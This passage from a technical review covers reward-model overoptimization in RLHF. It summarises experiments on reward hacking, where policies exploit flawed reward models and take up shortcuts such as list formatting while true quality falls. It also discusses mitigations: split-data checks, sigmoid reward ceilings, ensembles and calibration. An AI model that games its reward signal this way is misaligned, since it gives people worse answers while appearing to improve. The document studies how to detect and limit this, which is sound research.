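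The two scores agreed closely at first, but in the main run they separated after about 150,000 training samples, with the first reward model giving the higher score. A difference in scale can't easily explain this gap, because a gap caused by scale would have appeared from the start and grown in proportion to the score.

Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually did poorly when the 52-billion-parameter model scored them. Larger models from the second half also registered larger gains, but this is weaker evidence of robustness, since a more accurate model should give larger score differences anyway.

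The test misses any error that both halves of the data share. The same crowdworkers labelled both, so if they tended to reward confident mistakes, both reward models would learn to do the same. Agreement between the two models therefore doesn't rule out that the policy is exploiting its reward model, although a gap between their scores does show it. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

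The experiment is still a practical test for anyone about to optimize against a reward model:

1. Split the preference pairs into two halves, with all pairs from one prompt on the same side.
2. Train a reward model on each half with the same settings.
3. Score responses from the starting policy with both models, subtract each model's mean and divide by its fitted temperature.
4. Train the policy against the first model, and regularly score samples of its responses with both.
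5. Keep the checkpoint at which the second model's score is highest.

The last step uses the peak of the second score because a gap can open while the policy is still improving. Splitting by labeller as well would expose some of the errors that a split by prompt hides. The test requires one extra reward model. Each model is trained on only half of the data, so the gap may open earlier than with a model trained on all of it.

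### The 2022 curves and later findings

The best-known curves of overoptimization come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who worked with GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. They used the six-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized policies against them with PPO or best-of-n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

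best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each setting. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Under the second, the gain disappears at 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-n formula passed a demanding test. After fitting it with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, the researchers used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

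Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Four passes over the data gave the same gold score as one pass, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially better score. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

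Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO formula to the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a proof that true performance under inference-time methods such as best-of-n first improves and then declines, and that the decline is often inevitable.

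The effect of the amount of data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

In their model, response quality follows a normal distribution. The best of n random responses then exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest, so optimization stops improving responses beyond a certain point.

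They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80% for √M. For the larger models, the advantage of √log M over log M was small but statistically significant.

The rule implies that a developer with ten times as many comparisons should raise the KL budget by only about 2.3. It doesn't give a budget for PPO, however, because Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses without training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

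### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Several researchers have put the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry loss into the reward to limit the effect of extreme scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reasonably good reference response. Suppose labellers would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, the reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

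PaLM 2 policies were trained with PPO on Anthropic's conversations. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. The transformed reward, which is the log-sigmoid of the score minus this reference, gave higher win rates at every KL distance, and the policies relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all scores for a prompt by the same amount. The log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than raw scores, because its flat region then starts at an arbitrary point.

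*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. In the example of the invented references, if r_ref is the reward of an ordinary response, β has to be lowered to 0.114 for a genuine lead of 1.1 to still multiply the odds by 9. The flawed responses then make up about 6.5% of the policy's answers instead of 75%. The ceiling can't correct the ranking, and the flawed responses still gain, but it limits the effect of an extreme score.

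The table shows how a two-billion-parameter Gemma policy performed after one pass of PPO with different versions of the reward. The length-adjusted win rates compare each policy with the starting model, so 50% means no change.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Divided by running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.0% | 1.51 |
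| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid with reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid with reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the reward should have an upper limit and approach it gradually. Clipping probably failed because its bounds rise with the running mean, so they never set a fixed upper limit.

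Much of the improvement may come from a better balance between reward and KL penalty, not from the shape of the sigmoid. At any moment, minimum-maximum scaling only shifts and shrinks the scores, so it is equivalent to a stronger KL penalty. The sigmoid leads it by 3.8 points, which is less than twice the sampling error of that difference. Dividing by the standard deviation also only rescales the scores, but it leaves a much wider spread. In the same experiments, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the score and improved the win rate.

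Large rewards cause a separate problem for PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much more stable with the sigmoid. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, so some of the damage from large rewards comes from unstable training rather than errors in the reward model.

### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

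When one reward model overrates a response, others may score it lower. Coste and colleagues combined five models in two cautious ways, either taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Neither method led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and a quarter of the training labels flipped. Using the average without a penalty did lead to overoptimization when labels were flipped.

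With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it entirely. On the flipped labels, a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which clearly reduced the policy's performance. Unlike a uniform penalty, disagreement among the reward models thus indicated which responses to distrust.

Shared errors limit what an ensemble can achieve. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) analyse a simple case with normally distributed errors and a correlation of η between any two models. An ensemble of m models is then worth only

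m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7, and no number of models is worth more than 2. Coste and colleagues' models, which differed only in their random seeds, probably shared many errors.

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses directly addresses the shortage of data. Bai and colleagues did this, updating their reward models and policies about once a week. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

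They also ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies that differed only in the data used to train their reward models. The first reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The second was trained on the same number, but a third of the comparisons used responses that a reward model had selected, and another third used responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the improvement came from the choice of responses to compare, not the number of comparisons. The drawback is the cost of repeated labelling.

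### Margins can also be too small

A ceiling on the reward reduces the score differences that the policy learns from, which can slow learning. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt, and it equals half the average squared score difference between two such responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to this variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

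They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and ArmoRM as the gold model. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those of other models. The researchers made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing the ranking.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
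| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |

The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly, yet the gold score rose significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate models. Early in training, a learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM, which defined the gold score. Across the six reward models, the increase in gold score after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Variance and accuracy together predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

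Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale before training, so raw score size can't explain the result, and the result is not an argument for overconfidence. The squeezed model was slow because the scores it gave to the responses the policy was likely to write were nearly equal, compared with its range over all responses. Dividing every score by a temperature would change nothing once the rewards were normalized.

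The same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. In an experiment that trained several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise as much.

A developer who shrinks margins should therefore check the spread of scores over several responses to each prompt from the current policy. A small spread is right if labellers are divided about those responses. If labellers clearly prefer some of them, a small spread means the reward model is underconfident on the responses used to train the policy. Fu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they moved the steep part of the sigmoid to higher scores. The policy's scores started in the flat part and it learned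 slowly, and reward hacking appeared later.

### From miscalibration to exploitation

None of these experiments tested whether a reward model's calibration error predicts how badly a policy will exploit the model. The effect of uniform overconfidence follows from the objective, so it needs little further evidence. That local overconfidence causes exploitation is inferred from the mathematics and from experiments that measured something else. Hong and colleagues, for instance, found that their penalized reward model led to a steadily rising gold score, but they did not measure the model's calibration.

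Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were well calibrated on held-out pairs, but the scores still greatly overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the later policies. Much of the discrepancy arose because, during training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the competing models wrote every reply.

To test whether inflated margins caused the rest, the team recalculated the predictions from the reward model's choices alone, ignoring margin size. The result was about the same, which points to wrong choices more than to exaggerated confidence. But the test is inconclusive, because counting only choices also exaggerates. A later policy that scores only slightly higher in every comparison is counted as winning all of them.

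The team pointed out another possible cause. Suppose a reward model scores policy B's responses 2 points above A's and C's responses 2 points above B's, and both differences are calibrated. C then scores 4 points above A, which implies that labellers prefer C 98% of the time, but they may prefer it less often than that. A policy that improves in many small steps can therefore end up with an overconfident total margin even if the margin at each step was calibrated.

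Fu and colleagues report that predicted probabilities matched actual win rates well until reward hacking began. The mismatch after that point follows almost by definition, because reward hacking means that the score rises while the win rate falls. It would be more useful to know whether calibration on the policy's responses worsens before the win rate falls, since it could then serve as a warning.

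Testing the link directly would require reward models with the same accuracy but different calibration errors on the kinds of responses rare in the training data. Researchers would train a policy against each reward model, tuning β separately for each to rule out an effect of scale, and compare the highest gold scores the policies reach.
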